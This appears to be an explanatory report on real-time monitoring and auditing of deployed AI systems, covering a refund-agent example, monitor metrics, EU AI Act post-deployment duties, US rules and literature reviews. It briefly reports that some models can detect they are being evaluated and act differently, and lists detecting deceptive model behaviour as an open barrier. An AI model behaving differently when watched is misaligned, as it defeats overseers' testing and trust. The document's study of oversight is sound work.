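# Real-time monitoring and auditing of deployed AI systems: the research gap and the hybrid methods proposed to close it

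## What it means to monitor and audit an AI system in use

Monitoring and auditing are the two main ways to check how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves in use. Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of the system to catch problems while it runs. Auditing is a systematic examination of the system's behaviour or records against stated criteria, usually after the fact and ideally by someone independent. For example, a bank might monitor its loan-scoring model by tracking the error rate every morning, while an outside firm might audit the model by checking whether last year's loan decisions complied with discrimination law.

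Practitioners do not agree on where monitoring ends and auditing begins. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the difference as an open question. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement made after a system enters at least partial operation, which would also cover most audits. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) separates the two by timing, with auditing done on stored logs and monitoring done as the system runs. A company's own engineers could do both, so timing alone leaves out the independence that makes an audit useful to outsiders and that some laws require.

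Monitoring and auditing cover the whole deployed system, which includes the model, the data that feed it, the software and tools around it, and the people who run it and act on its outputs. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, add that such a system works on live data and that its outputs affect users, other software or an organisation's decisions.

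An online retailer might let an AI agent answer customers and pay out refunds. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, in this case an order database and a payment service. Companies have already had to pay for mistakes made by customer-service chatbots. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a discount within 90 days. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

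### Why tests before release are not enough

The retailer should test the agent before letting it handle anyone's money. One difficulty with testing is that the same agent can handle the same request differently from one run to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models simulated airline customer-service tasks, including refunds and cancellations, and ran each task five times. They scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time, or fails every time, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04. Average consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

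Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in those simulations. The newest models broke far fewer rules overall, and severe violations were rare. But another language model did the judging, so its errors affect the counts. Rabanser and colleagues point out that consistency matters more in customer service than in uses such as coding assistance, because no person checks the agent's action before it takes effect.

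More testing would help with some of this, but less with rare errors. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeated runs with varied wording. If the refund agent makes a particular mistake once in 5,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests will miss it about four times out of five. At 1,000 live requests a day, the same mistake will occur about once every five days.

Testing a system before deployment cannot cover everything that changes once it is in use. The retailer revises its policy, the model's vendor ships an update, and customers use phrasings that the testers didn't think of. The standard for good performance may also depend on where the system is used. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) gives the example of a treatment recommender trained on data from several hospitals, which may have to adjust its advice to the protocols of the hospital that uses it. Rao and colleagues also warn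 that some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

### One refund, from event to response

Suppose that on a Monday morning the retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, but the agent keeps reading an old copy of the policy. That afternoon a customer asks for a refund on $120 headphones she bought 45 days ago, and the agent grants it. To notice and correct the error, the retailer needs a monitoring process, which Naveed and colleagues divide into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. In this case, the refund must appear in a log and in a measurement that crosses a threshold and triggers an alert, which the retailer must then investigate and respond to.

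The event is the payment. The payment service accepts the instruction, the customer says thank you, and no error message appears. Naveed and colleagues call this a silent failure, meaning that the system stays available and returns valid responses while doing the wrong thing. Every later step can also fail silently.

A useful log would hold the customer's message, the purchase date, the instruction to the payment service, the amount, the model version and the version of the policy that the agent read. If the retailer keeps only the chat text, it has no record of the payment. Rao and colleagues report that fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure is a known barrier. In the retailer's case, the chat software, the order database and the payment service might each hold part of the record, with no common case number to link them.

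Measurement turns the log into results that staff can compare with an expectation. A small program might count the days between purchase and refund, or a second language model might grade each decision against the policy. Onnes stresses that people outside the monitored system must set the expectation; the monitor only flags departures from it. Perhaps the worst failure in the chain occurs when the checking program reads the same outdated policy as the agent, because it then passes every wrong refund and the dashboard shows perfect compliance.

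One late refund may be a goodwill gesture, so the retailer sets a threshold, such as a number of flagged refunds per day. Staff would normally base the threshold on an earlier period. If the agent was already making mistakes then, those mistakes count as normal.

Crossing the threshold sends an alert, which needs to reach someone with the time and authority to act on it. The alert may instead go to a mailbox that nobody is responsible for, or arrive among so many false alarms that staff have stopped reading them. Naveed and colleagues list both unclear ownership and alert fatigue among the difficulties they collected from practice.

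The investigation has to find the cause, and the symptom can be misleading. A reviewer who sees an over-generous refund may suspect the model and write to the vendor, when the fault is in a text file on the retailer's own server. She may also assume the refund was a one-off and close the case. She is unlikely to be able to tell these explanations apart unless the log recorded which policy the agent had read.

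The last step is the response, which here means suspending refunds for older purchases, replacing the file and deciding whether to reclaim any money. Some organisations have not planned for this step. One participant in NIST's workshops, quoted by Rao and colleagues, found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A response can also fail unnoticed, for instance if the agent keeps a second copy of the old policy in temporary storage. Only new measurements after the repair would reveal that.

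### How fast is fast enough

Monitoring is real-time if it is fast enough to allow action before the harm is done. That may mean milliseconds, minutes or days, depending on the harm, and the retailer would probably want checks at several speeds.

A check that can block an action runs after the agent decides on the action and before it takes effect. It suits actions whose harm the retailer cannot easily undo, such as a $5,000 refund to a bank account that the customer added ten minutes ago. But every customer has to wait for the check, and it can use only what the retailer knows at that moment. If it wrongly blocks a refund, it withholds money from somebody who is owed it.

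Alerting a person within minutes suits errors that are tolerable once but serious when repeated. PYMNTS reports that in April 2025, a support bot at the coding start-up Cursor told a developer that each subscription was now limited to one device. No such policy existed, and the claim had spread on Reddit and Hacker News before the company corrected it. Blocking every unusual sentence would make a support bot useless, but a person who learned of the invented rule quickly could have stopped the bot from repeating it.

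Some harm can't be seen in any single case and can only be found by analyzing stored records. For example, the agent might refuse refunds more often to customers who write in broken English. Other problems have no obvious moment at which to raise an alarm. Alamdari and colleagues use the rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, which is met whether payment comes the next day or months later. Similarly, when a promised refund hasn't arrived, it can be impossible for a long time to tell whether it is late or will never come.

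Faster monitoring is therefore not always better. Naveed and colleagues do not treat continuous monitoring as more mature than scheduled monitoring, because the right choice depends on how soon the evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be, what the checks cost and how much judgement they need. Practitioners have not yet settled on how often to monitor, and one of the questions in NIST's collection is "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

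### Measuring the monitor

Checking whether a monitor works requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer or actual outcome for each case. For a refund, the ground truth is whether the customer was entitled to the money. The retailer may learn this only when the parcel reaches the warehouse two weeks later, and may never learn it about a customer who was wrongly refused and gave up. Naveed and colleagues note that corrective action can also remove the evidence. If a check blocks a refund, for example, the retailer may never find out whether the parcel would have come back in good order.

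Suppose for the moment that the ground truth is available. The agent makes 1,000 refund decisions in a day, and 20 are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of faulty cases that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are faulty, 16 of 65, or about 25%. So even with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, reviewers get about three false alarms for every real error. If only 2 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the same rates would produce about 50 false alarms for one or two real errors, and precision would fall to roughly 3%.

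Recall is the hardest of these figures to establish in practice because it depends on errors the monitor didn't flag. A reviewer who checked 100 of the 935 unflagged decisions at random would have a nearly two-in-three chance of finding none of the four mistakes, and if she found none, she might reasonably conclude that the monitor misses nothing.

Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a problem and the alarm. If the outdated policy raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 60 a day, and the monitor catches the new errors at the same rate as the old ones, daily flags rise from about 65 to about 95. An alarm set to go off above 80 flags a day would very probably sound at the end of the first day, after about 60 wrong decisions. If the retailer relied on a monthly reconciliation of its accounts instead, the system would make about 1,800 wrong decisions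 before the retailer found the problem. Setting the alarm at 70 would catch smaller problems sooner, but it would cause false alarms on roughly one ordinary day in four, compared with about one in forty at 80.

When ground truth is missing, many monitors look instead for drift, which is a change after deployment in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, or in the system's behaviour. All three can affect the refund agent. After Christmas it receives a different mix of requests. When the return period changes, some requests that it should once have approved should now be refused. When the vendor updates the model, the agent may start to answer the same requests differently. The retailer can see the first and last changes in its logs without knowing any correct answers. But as Naveed and colleagues caution, a shift in a model's outputs does not by itself show that its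 performance has got worse. Approved refunds may jump in January only because people are returning presents.

### What the monitor can see

How much a monitor can detect also depends on access. With black-box access, an overseer can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its source code, architecture or weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Most businesses that build on another company's model are in this position. With internal access, an overseer can also use tools such as an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state instead of its text.

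The retailer has only black-box access to the model it rents, but full access to its own order records and payment logs. An outside auditor may have neither unless the retailer or the vendor grants it. Rao and colleagues cite a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation before release needs access to model internals, and they hold that the same applies to systems in use. Logs would be enough to check many rules. For example, they would show whether the agent shipped a replacement before confirming payment, and the model's weights would add nothing. Internals matter more when the same visible behaviour could have an innocent or a worrying explanation.

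### What there is to monitor, and where

The agent could fail in ways other than issuing wrong refunds. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, drawn from workshops and published work. The refund examples are illustrations.

| Category | Question | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refund decisions that follow the policy |
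| Operations | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Response times, failed calls to the payment service |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers understand why the agent refused them |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Customers who trick the agent into paying |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and other rules? | Refunds within the period that consumer law sets |
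| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups fare worse over millions of decisions |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A fraudulent refund is a security problem and also means the agent has stopped following the policy. An agent can also succeed in one category and fail in another. It may answer within a second and never go offline, but still refuse refunds to people who qualify for them.

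A second way to divide the work is by where in the system it happens. Naveed and colleagues distinguish five layers of a production system. Data preparation supplies the order history and the policy text. Inference turns the model's input into an output. The agent layer covers planning, memory and tool use, and the serving infrastructure provides the computers, networks and storage that everything runs on. The application is the top layer, where customers and staff deal with the results.

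A fault in one layer often shows up in another. The outdated policy file is a fault in data preparation, but its effect appears in the application, where the retailer loses money. A monitor that checked only inference would miss the fault, because the answer was fluent and faithful to the text the model received. Similarly, the final message can be correct even when there is a fault in the agent layer, such as the agent sending a payment instruction twice.

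No single source of judgement covers all of this at a bearable cost, so methods usually combine several. The word "hybrid" has no agreed meaning in this literature. Naveed and colleagues use it for systems that mix scheduled and real-time monitoring, while Onnes uses it for teams of people and AI systems. For the problems above, it is more useful to call a method hybrid when it combines two or more different sources of judgement so that each covers a weakness of another. Four such combinations are human labels with automated judges, language models with formal logic, cheap screens with more expensive reviewers, and a company's internal records with outside verification.

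## What laws and standards require after deployment

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for AI systems in use as well as those about to go on sale. Most of these duties cover only high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that high-risk uses include filtering job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness and dispatching emergency services. The retailer's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk.

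The Act divides responsibility for a system that ranks job applicants between its provider and its deployer. The provider is the software company that sells the system under its own name, and the deployer is the employer that uses it. Their main duties after deployment are as follows.

| Duty | Who | Time limit | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | Logging must work over the system's lifetime | For most systems, which events to log and in what detail |
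| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months | When a longer period is "appropriate" |
| Monitor operation (Article 26) | Deployer | None for the checks; warnings of risk "without undue delay" | How often to check, what to measure, what level should cause concern |
| Run a post-market monitoring system (Article 72) | Provider | Throughout the system's lifetime | Metrics, sample sizes, frequency, alarm thresholds |
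| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2, 10 or 15 days after becoming aware | How soon the provider ought to become aware |

### When the duties start

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on logging, log retention and monitoring by deployers. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys. In the regulation's recitals (its explanatory preamble), the EU attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

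It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. They are in a different chapter of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles for AI in regulated products, which is earlier than under the original Act. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date for incident reporting.

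This earlier date may achieve little. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start only if its design changes significantly after that date. On a literal reading, that exempts every system sold today from Articles 72 and 73 too. Article 72 also obliges providers to check compliance with requirements that don't yet bind them. A cautious provider may start monitoring now, but an authority would probably struggle to penalise one that waited.

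The same exemption will matter well after 2027. Under the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can go on selling units of the same model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design stays the same. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for years while the applicants and the job market changed, because that kind of drift isn't a change of design. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

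### Duties to record

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For the hiring system, the provider has to work out for itself which events serve the article's three purposes.

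*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who is responsible for what, or to oversight that nobody really exercised. A log might show that a recruiter accepted the system's ranking at 10:42, but not whether she had opened any of the applications. This is an interpretation of the law. Article 12 mentions human interactions only in the biometric case, but its purpose of monitoring a system's operation gives the argument some support.

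The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for some kinds of checking. An employer that runs one graduate intake a year and deletes its logs after six months could not compare the logs of two intakes, and might miss a gradual fall in the ranking of older applicants. The Act allows longer retention where the system's purpose calls for it, subject to data-protection law. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, so an authority investigating a complaint could find a full description of how the system was meant to work but no logs of what it did.

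Each party's duty to keep logs covers only the logs it controls. If the provider built the hiring system on a language model rented from another company, part of the record may be on that company's servers. Article 25 partly deals with this by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. The provider must also give authorities access to the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request. None of these articles gives such access to rejected applicants or outside researchers.

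### Duties to review

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must monitor the hiring system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The provider writes those instructions, which must state the accuracy it measured in testing and the metrics it used. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and it requires results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". If the instructions give only one overall figure, the employer has no benchmark for noticing that the system has become worse at assessing, say, applicants with foreign degrees.

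Article 26 of the AI Act treats a financial institution as having met its monitoring duty if it complies with the internal-governance rules in financial-services law. What the bank must do in practice to monitor its loan-scoring model is therefore mostly set outside the Act.

The provider's duty is broader. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, it must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, in proportion to the risk. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The data, which may come from deployers or other sources, are meant to let the provider evaluate the system's "continuous compliance". Here "continuous" describes the compliance, not how often it must be checked. Article 17 supports this reading, since it requires the provider to set out its own testing procedures and how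 often to carry them out.

Article 72 of the original Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set a template for the monitoring plan in a binding measure. The Omnibus instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. According to the recitals, this change lets providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation. Providers must still have a plan and include it in the technical documentation.

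There is a reasonable case for flexibility, because a hiring system and a pump controller in a waterworks need quite different checks. But flexibility may also make it hard for an authority to compare two plans or show that one is inadequate. One provider might sample 50 decisions a quarter while a competitor samples 5,000 a week, and Article 72 sets no minimum sampling rate. The proportionality requirement would rule out some plans, but an authority would have to argue the point case by case.

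### Duties to report

A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets reporting deadlines that depend on the outcome of the incident. The provider must generally report as soon as it has established that a causal link between the system and the incident is at least reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may submit an incomplete report to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities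 before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

All these time limits start when the company becomes aware of the problem. If the hiring system begins to discriminate on 1 March and nobody notices until 1 September, a report on 16 September is on time, 199 days after the problem began. Article 73 thus limits the delay between discovery and report but not the delay before discovery, which is likely to be much longer for a silent failure. It may even slightly discourage monitoring, because a company that checks less often has fewer incidents to report. Article 72's duty to collect data actively counters this only weakly, because it doesn't state how often the company must do so.

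*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act as vague about how serious an incident must be. The Act specifies that harm to health, property or the environment must be "serious", but does not say this about breaches of fundamental rights. On a literal reading, a single discriminatory rejection of a job applicant would be reportable, although the employer might recognise the discrimination only from a pattern across many decisions.

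The European Commission was due to issue guidance on these questions by 2 August 2025 and opened a consultation on a draft that September. The draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), describes incident reporting as an early-warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. The Commission had not yet published a final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to at least May 2026.

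Some reports will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus makes the Office the sole supervisor of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office will also supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This could make patterns easier to detect, since one office would see incidents from many countries.

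### Duties to intervene, and whether the law demands real-time monitoring

The Act requires quick action once someone finds a problem. An employer that has reason to think the hiring system poses a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the authority. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 14 also requires the system to be designed so that people can override an output or stop the system safely.

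The Act does not generally require real-time monitoring, although companies and commentators sometimes claim that it does. Its definition of "real-time" concerns remote biometric identification that happens without significant delay, which is a kind of surveillance rather than a way of supervising AI. The logging rules require a record but do not require anyone to read it the same day. Reporting cannot happen before the harm is done, because an event counts as a serious incident only once harm has happened.

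Article 14 provides the better argument for the claim. It requires that high-risk systems allow effective human oversight while they are in use, and that the people in charge be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to detect anomalies and intervene. The provider of a system that controls an electricity grid probably could not meet that requirement without live measurements and alarms. For the hiring system, it would probably be enough for a person to review each day's rankings before any rejections go out. The law can therefore require fast monitoring of a particular system, but the speed required depends on the risk, and the text gives no figure.

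Two provisions come closer to requiring a check before the harm. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans certain systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The EU's recitals mention possible safeguards such as filtering prompts and outputs while the system runs, cleaning data, and letting users report abuse. A large image service could hardly rely on a monthly review, but the law still leaves the choice of measures to the provider.

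### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, on which many AI systems are built. Providers of those with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* traces this duty to Article 55 and notes that the draft guidance, which concerns Article 73, does not cover it. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies may show compliance by signing the Code or by other means.

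Under the Code, signatories should watch for evidence after release that a model's risks have become unacceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, bounties for finding faults, and privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs. The deadlines for reporting incidents resemble those of Article 73: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Code adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. As under Article 73, these deadlines run from when the company learns of its model's involvement. Signatories also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

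These model rules are further along than those for high-risk systems. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* says formal enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. But a model provider may see only its own part of a deployed system. The vendor behind the retailer's refund agent could track misuse across all its customers without any way to know that one retailer's policy file was out of date.

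### The United States

For federal agencies, the main document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must keep monitoring these systems, with periodic human review, for falling performance and for changes in the systems, their data or their context. If a system doesn't meet the memorandum's minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it. Agencies choose the metrics and intervals themselves, and the memorandum doesn't bind companies in general.

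State legislatures have focused more on independent checks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that Illinois's SB 315, a law on the most advanced AI, provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit could find a fault as late as a year after it began. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that California had enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 (*Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*). In their 2025 versions, SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify AI developers under state supervision, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

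### Technical standards

Technical standards could supply the numbers missing from the EU's legal text. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and under the Act, a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard for logging or accuracy would therefore be very influential, even though providers could choose another method. The recitals of July 2026 still describe the preparation of these standards as delayed.

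The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging. Both were still drafts in 2025. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, has been available since 2023 and covers monitoring and event logs. Under this standard, each organisation decides what to measure and when, so a certificate shows that a company has a process for choosing thresholds, but not that the thresholds are good.

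Even finished standards may not make clear what providers must do, since a horizontal standard, which applies across sectors, has to suit both border control and school admissions. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which implies that legislators did not think adequate ones existed. Where a provider has no harmonised standard to apply, the Act requires its technical documentation to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. The documentation must also explain why the performance metrics suit the system.

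## What literature reviews and practitioner workshops show about the gap

The AI Act and the draft standards largely leave companies to choose their own metrics, sampling rates and alarm thresholds. To choose them well, a company has to rely on published research or its own experience. According to practitioner workshops and several reviews that count and sort published work, the research contains many methods for detecting that something about a system has changed, but much less evidence on how well those methods work in live use or how to find the cause of a problem after an alarm.

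### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues' March 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4, drew on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The first two workshops were by invitation, one with 33 experts from federal agencies and the other with 26 from universities, civil society and industry. The third, for NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. The report gives a total of over 250 participants, although these figures add up to 216. For the review, the team began with five papers recommended by NIST experts and found the rest through searches, reference lists and suggestions from participants. They included papers that described real cases of monitoring or advanced the methods for measuring systems in use. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by topic.

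Some of the problems that came up affect every kind of monitoring. Practitioners have no trusted guidelines for choosing methods, and one participant asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools. They often can't see inside the models they use, and companies share little information about incidents. Vendors release new features faster than human reviewers can adapt. Competition discourages careful oversight, and qualified staff are hard to find. An employer may not even know which AI systems its staff use, because some employees ask chatbots work questions through personal accounts.

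Rao and colleagues also list problems specific to each of their six categories. They separate gaps (under-explored areas) from barriers (known obstacles), though they acknowledge that the two overlap.

| Category | Gaps | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Comparing models systematically; setting baselines and thresholds | Detecting drift and decline; lack of good ground truth; the effort of tracking performance over long periods |
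| Operations | Costs other than computing | Logs scattered across the infrastructure |
| Human factors | How people and AI systems influence each other; who the users are, what they want and how they behave; unused usage data | The effort of collecting user feedback |
| Security | None specific to security | Detecting deceptive behaviour by a model |
| Compliance | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service | A complex and changing set of policies |
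| Large-scale impacts | Measures of benefit to people; incident records that capture widespread harm | Tracing the effects of models whose weights anyone can download |

Many security problems, such as the lack of an agreed way to report flaws, are in the list that applies to every category, so the short entry for security doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved.

Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, while security came up more in the papers. Operations and compliance made up a small share of both. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may therefore be under-researched. This is plausible, but the comparison is rough because they counted individual statements from the workshops and whole papers from the literature. One talkative participant could add a dozen statements, whereas a paper counted once per category regardless of how much of it was on that topic.

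The participants' examples are more persuasive than the counts. One participant asked how to document the way users change their behaviour as they get used to a system. In the hiring example, a recruiter might open 50 applications in her first week and only the top ten by her third month. The ranking system would make the same errors as before, but those errors would affect more applicants' chances, and a monitor that checked only the rankings would detect no change. Participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and the unhappy ones to answer, so asking users directly could give skewed results.

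The workshops are good evidence that these problems exist, but weak evidence of how common they are. NIST restricted the small workshops to people with insight into monitoring, and more than half of the participants at the large one identified as academic researchers (they could choose several roles). A retailer that bought a refund agent and never checked it would probably not have attended. NIST worked from notes instead of recordings, so the quotations are only near-verbatim.

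### Who has tested monitoring in live use

Naveed and colleagues asked a narrower question in their 2026 review: what evidence is there that monitoring works? They screened about 6,900 documents and kept 94 sources. Of these, 37 are academic publications and 57 are grey literature, which is material published outside academic journals and conferences: 39 websites for monitoring tools, 16 preprints, a blog post and a technical report. Sixteen sources report practitioners' experiences. The other 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, and their evidence breaks down as follows.

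| Evidence that the approach works | Academic | Grey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Only nine of the 78 sources include an evaluation in live production. Another 45 have no evaluation at all, but 42 of those are grey literature, mainly product websites, so they don't show that most research on monitoring goes untested. Among the academic sources, a third have a live evaluation and only three have no evaluation. That third probably overstates the share for academic research as a whole, because Naveed and colleagues excluded any approach that practitioners had neither developed nor used, however well it did on a benchmark.

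Most of the offline evaluations replay stored data and check whether the monitor finds known faults. This can establish recall and the false-alarm rate for those faults, but not whether busy staff act on the alarms or how the monitor performs on faults that nobody thought to put in the test data. Even the live evaluations concentrate on technical measures such as accuracy and speed. Naveed and colleagues found little evidence on whether monitoring helps the people who run a system or improves business results.

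Among vendors, Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its platform, Superwise reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs, and Sentry reports that its users resolve incidents 20–30% faster. The first two figures measure uptake, and the third is Sentry's own account of its product's benefits. None of them is a recall or false-alarm rate, and a tool could process 10 billion outputs while missing most of the faulty ones.

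The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, which includes chatbots and agents. Fifty of the 94 sources cover it, but 46 of those are grey literature, and 33 are tool websites. Many of these tools use an automated judge to grade answers. Naveed and colleagues consider the evidence weak on whether these judges agree with users and experts, or stay reliable when the model or subject changes.

A second review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It examined 44 studies that try to turn principles such as fairness and accountability into working parts of a system. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the engineering work of deploying and maintaining models. Many of the studies propose a design or prototype, but fewer test it in realistic production or over a long period.

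Another team might have chosen a different set of 44 studies. When two reviewers read the full texts and decided which studies to include, their agreement was only 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion. The two reviews also share some studies, so they are not fully independent.

Both teams could have missed relevant work that uses different terms from theirs. Naveed and colleagues searched for sources with a term such as "machine learning", "LLM" or "AI model" in the title, but their list left out "artificial intelligence". They also did not search for "audit", "surveillance" or "guardrail". A hospital's study of "post-market surveillance of artificial intelligence" could therefore have entered the review only through another paper's citations. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that useful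 methods may appear in research that is "simply framed differently".

An earlier review by the same Monash University group shows how much such choices affect the results. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) covered 136 studies, of which 36 (26%) were grey literature, compared with 61% in the 2026 review. Some of the increase may reflect the recent growth in commercial tools, but the team had also changed its question. The 2025 review covered monitoring of machine learning in general, while the later one required a connection to real production. That requirement favours grey literature, because most product websites claim such a connection and many academic papers lack one.

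Some of the team's 2025 findings carried over to the 2026 review. In 2025 the team reported that performance and drift received far more attention than responsible use, that researchers often overlooked the difficulties practitioners face, and that automated monitoring users can adapt to their needs was scarce. The 2026 review is more specific about this scarcity because it looks at automation separately for each stage of the work.

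### What researchers have studied well, and what they have neglected

Detecting changes in a model's inputs and outputs is the best-developed part of the field. Engineers can copy the data to a separate monitoring service so the checks don't slow the predictions. Nirujan and colleagues describe a phishing detector built this way. It handled 2,300 requests a second with a delay of about 50 milliseconds each, and its monitor detected drift within 18 seconds.

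No single measure of drift suits every case. Nirujan and colleagues describe Augur, a framework that introduces artificial drift during development and compares several statistical measures with the resulting loss of performance. Kullback–Leibler divergence could give an early sign of change, while energy distance rose more steadily as performance declined. An engineer who wants early warning might therefore choose a different measure from one who wants to avoid reacting to brief fluctuations.

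Concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, is the most important kind of drift but has received the least attention. Only two of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review cover monitoring for it. For example, if a recession makes borrowers with a given income and job less likely to repay, loan applications and the bank's scores for them may look the same as last year's, but more of the scores will be wrong. A monitor that compares this year's inputs and outputs with last year's would miss the change, and the bank could detect it only once borrowers started to default.

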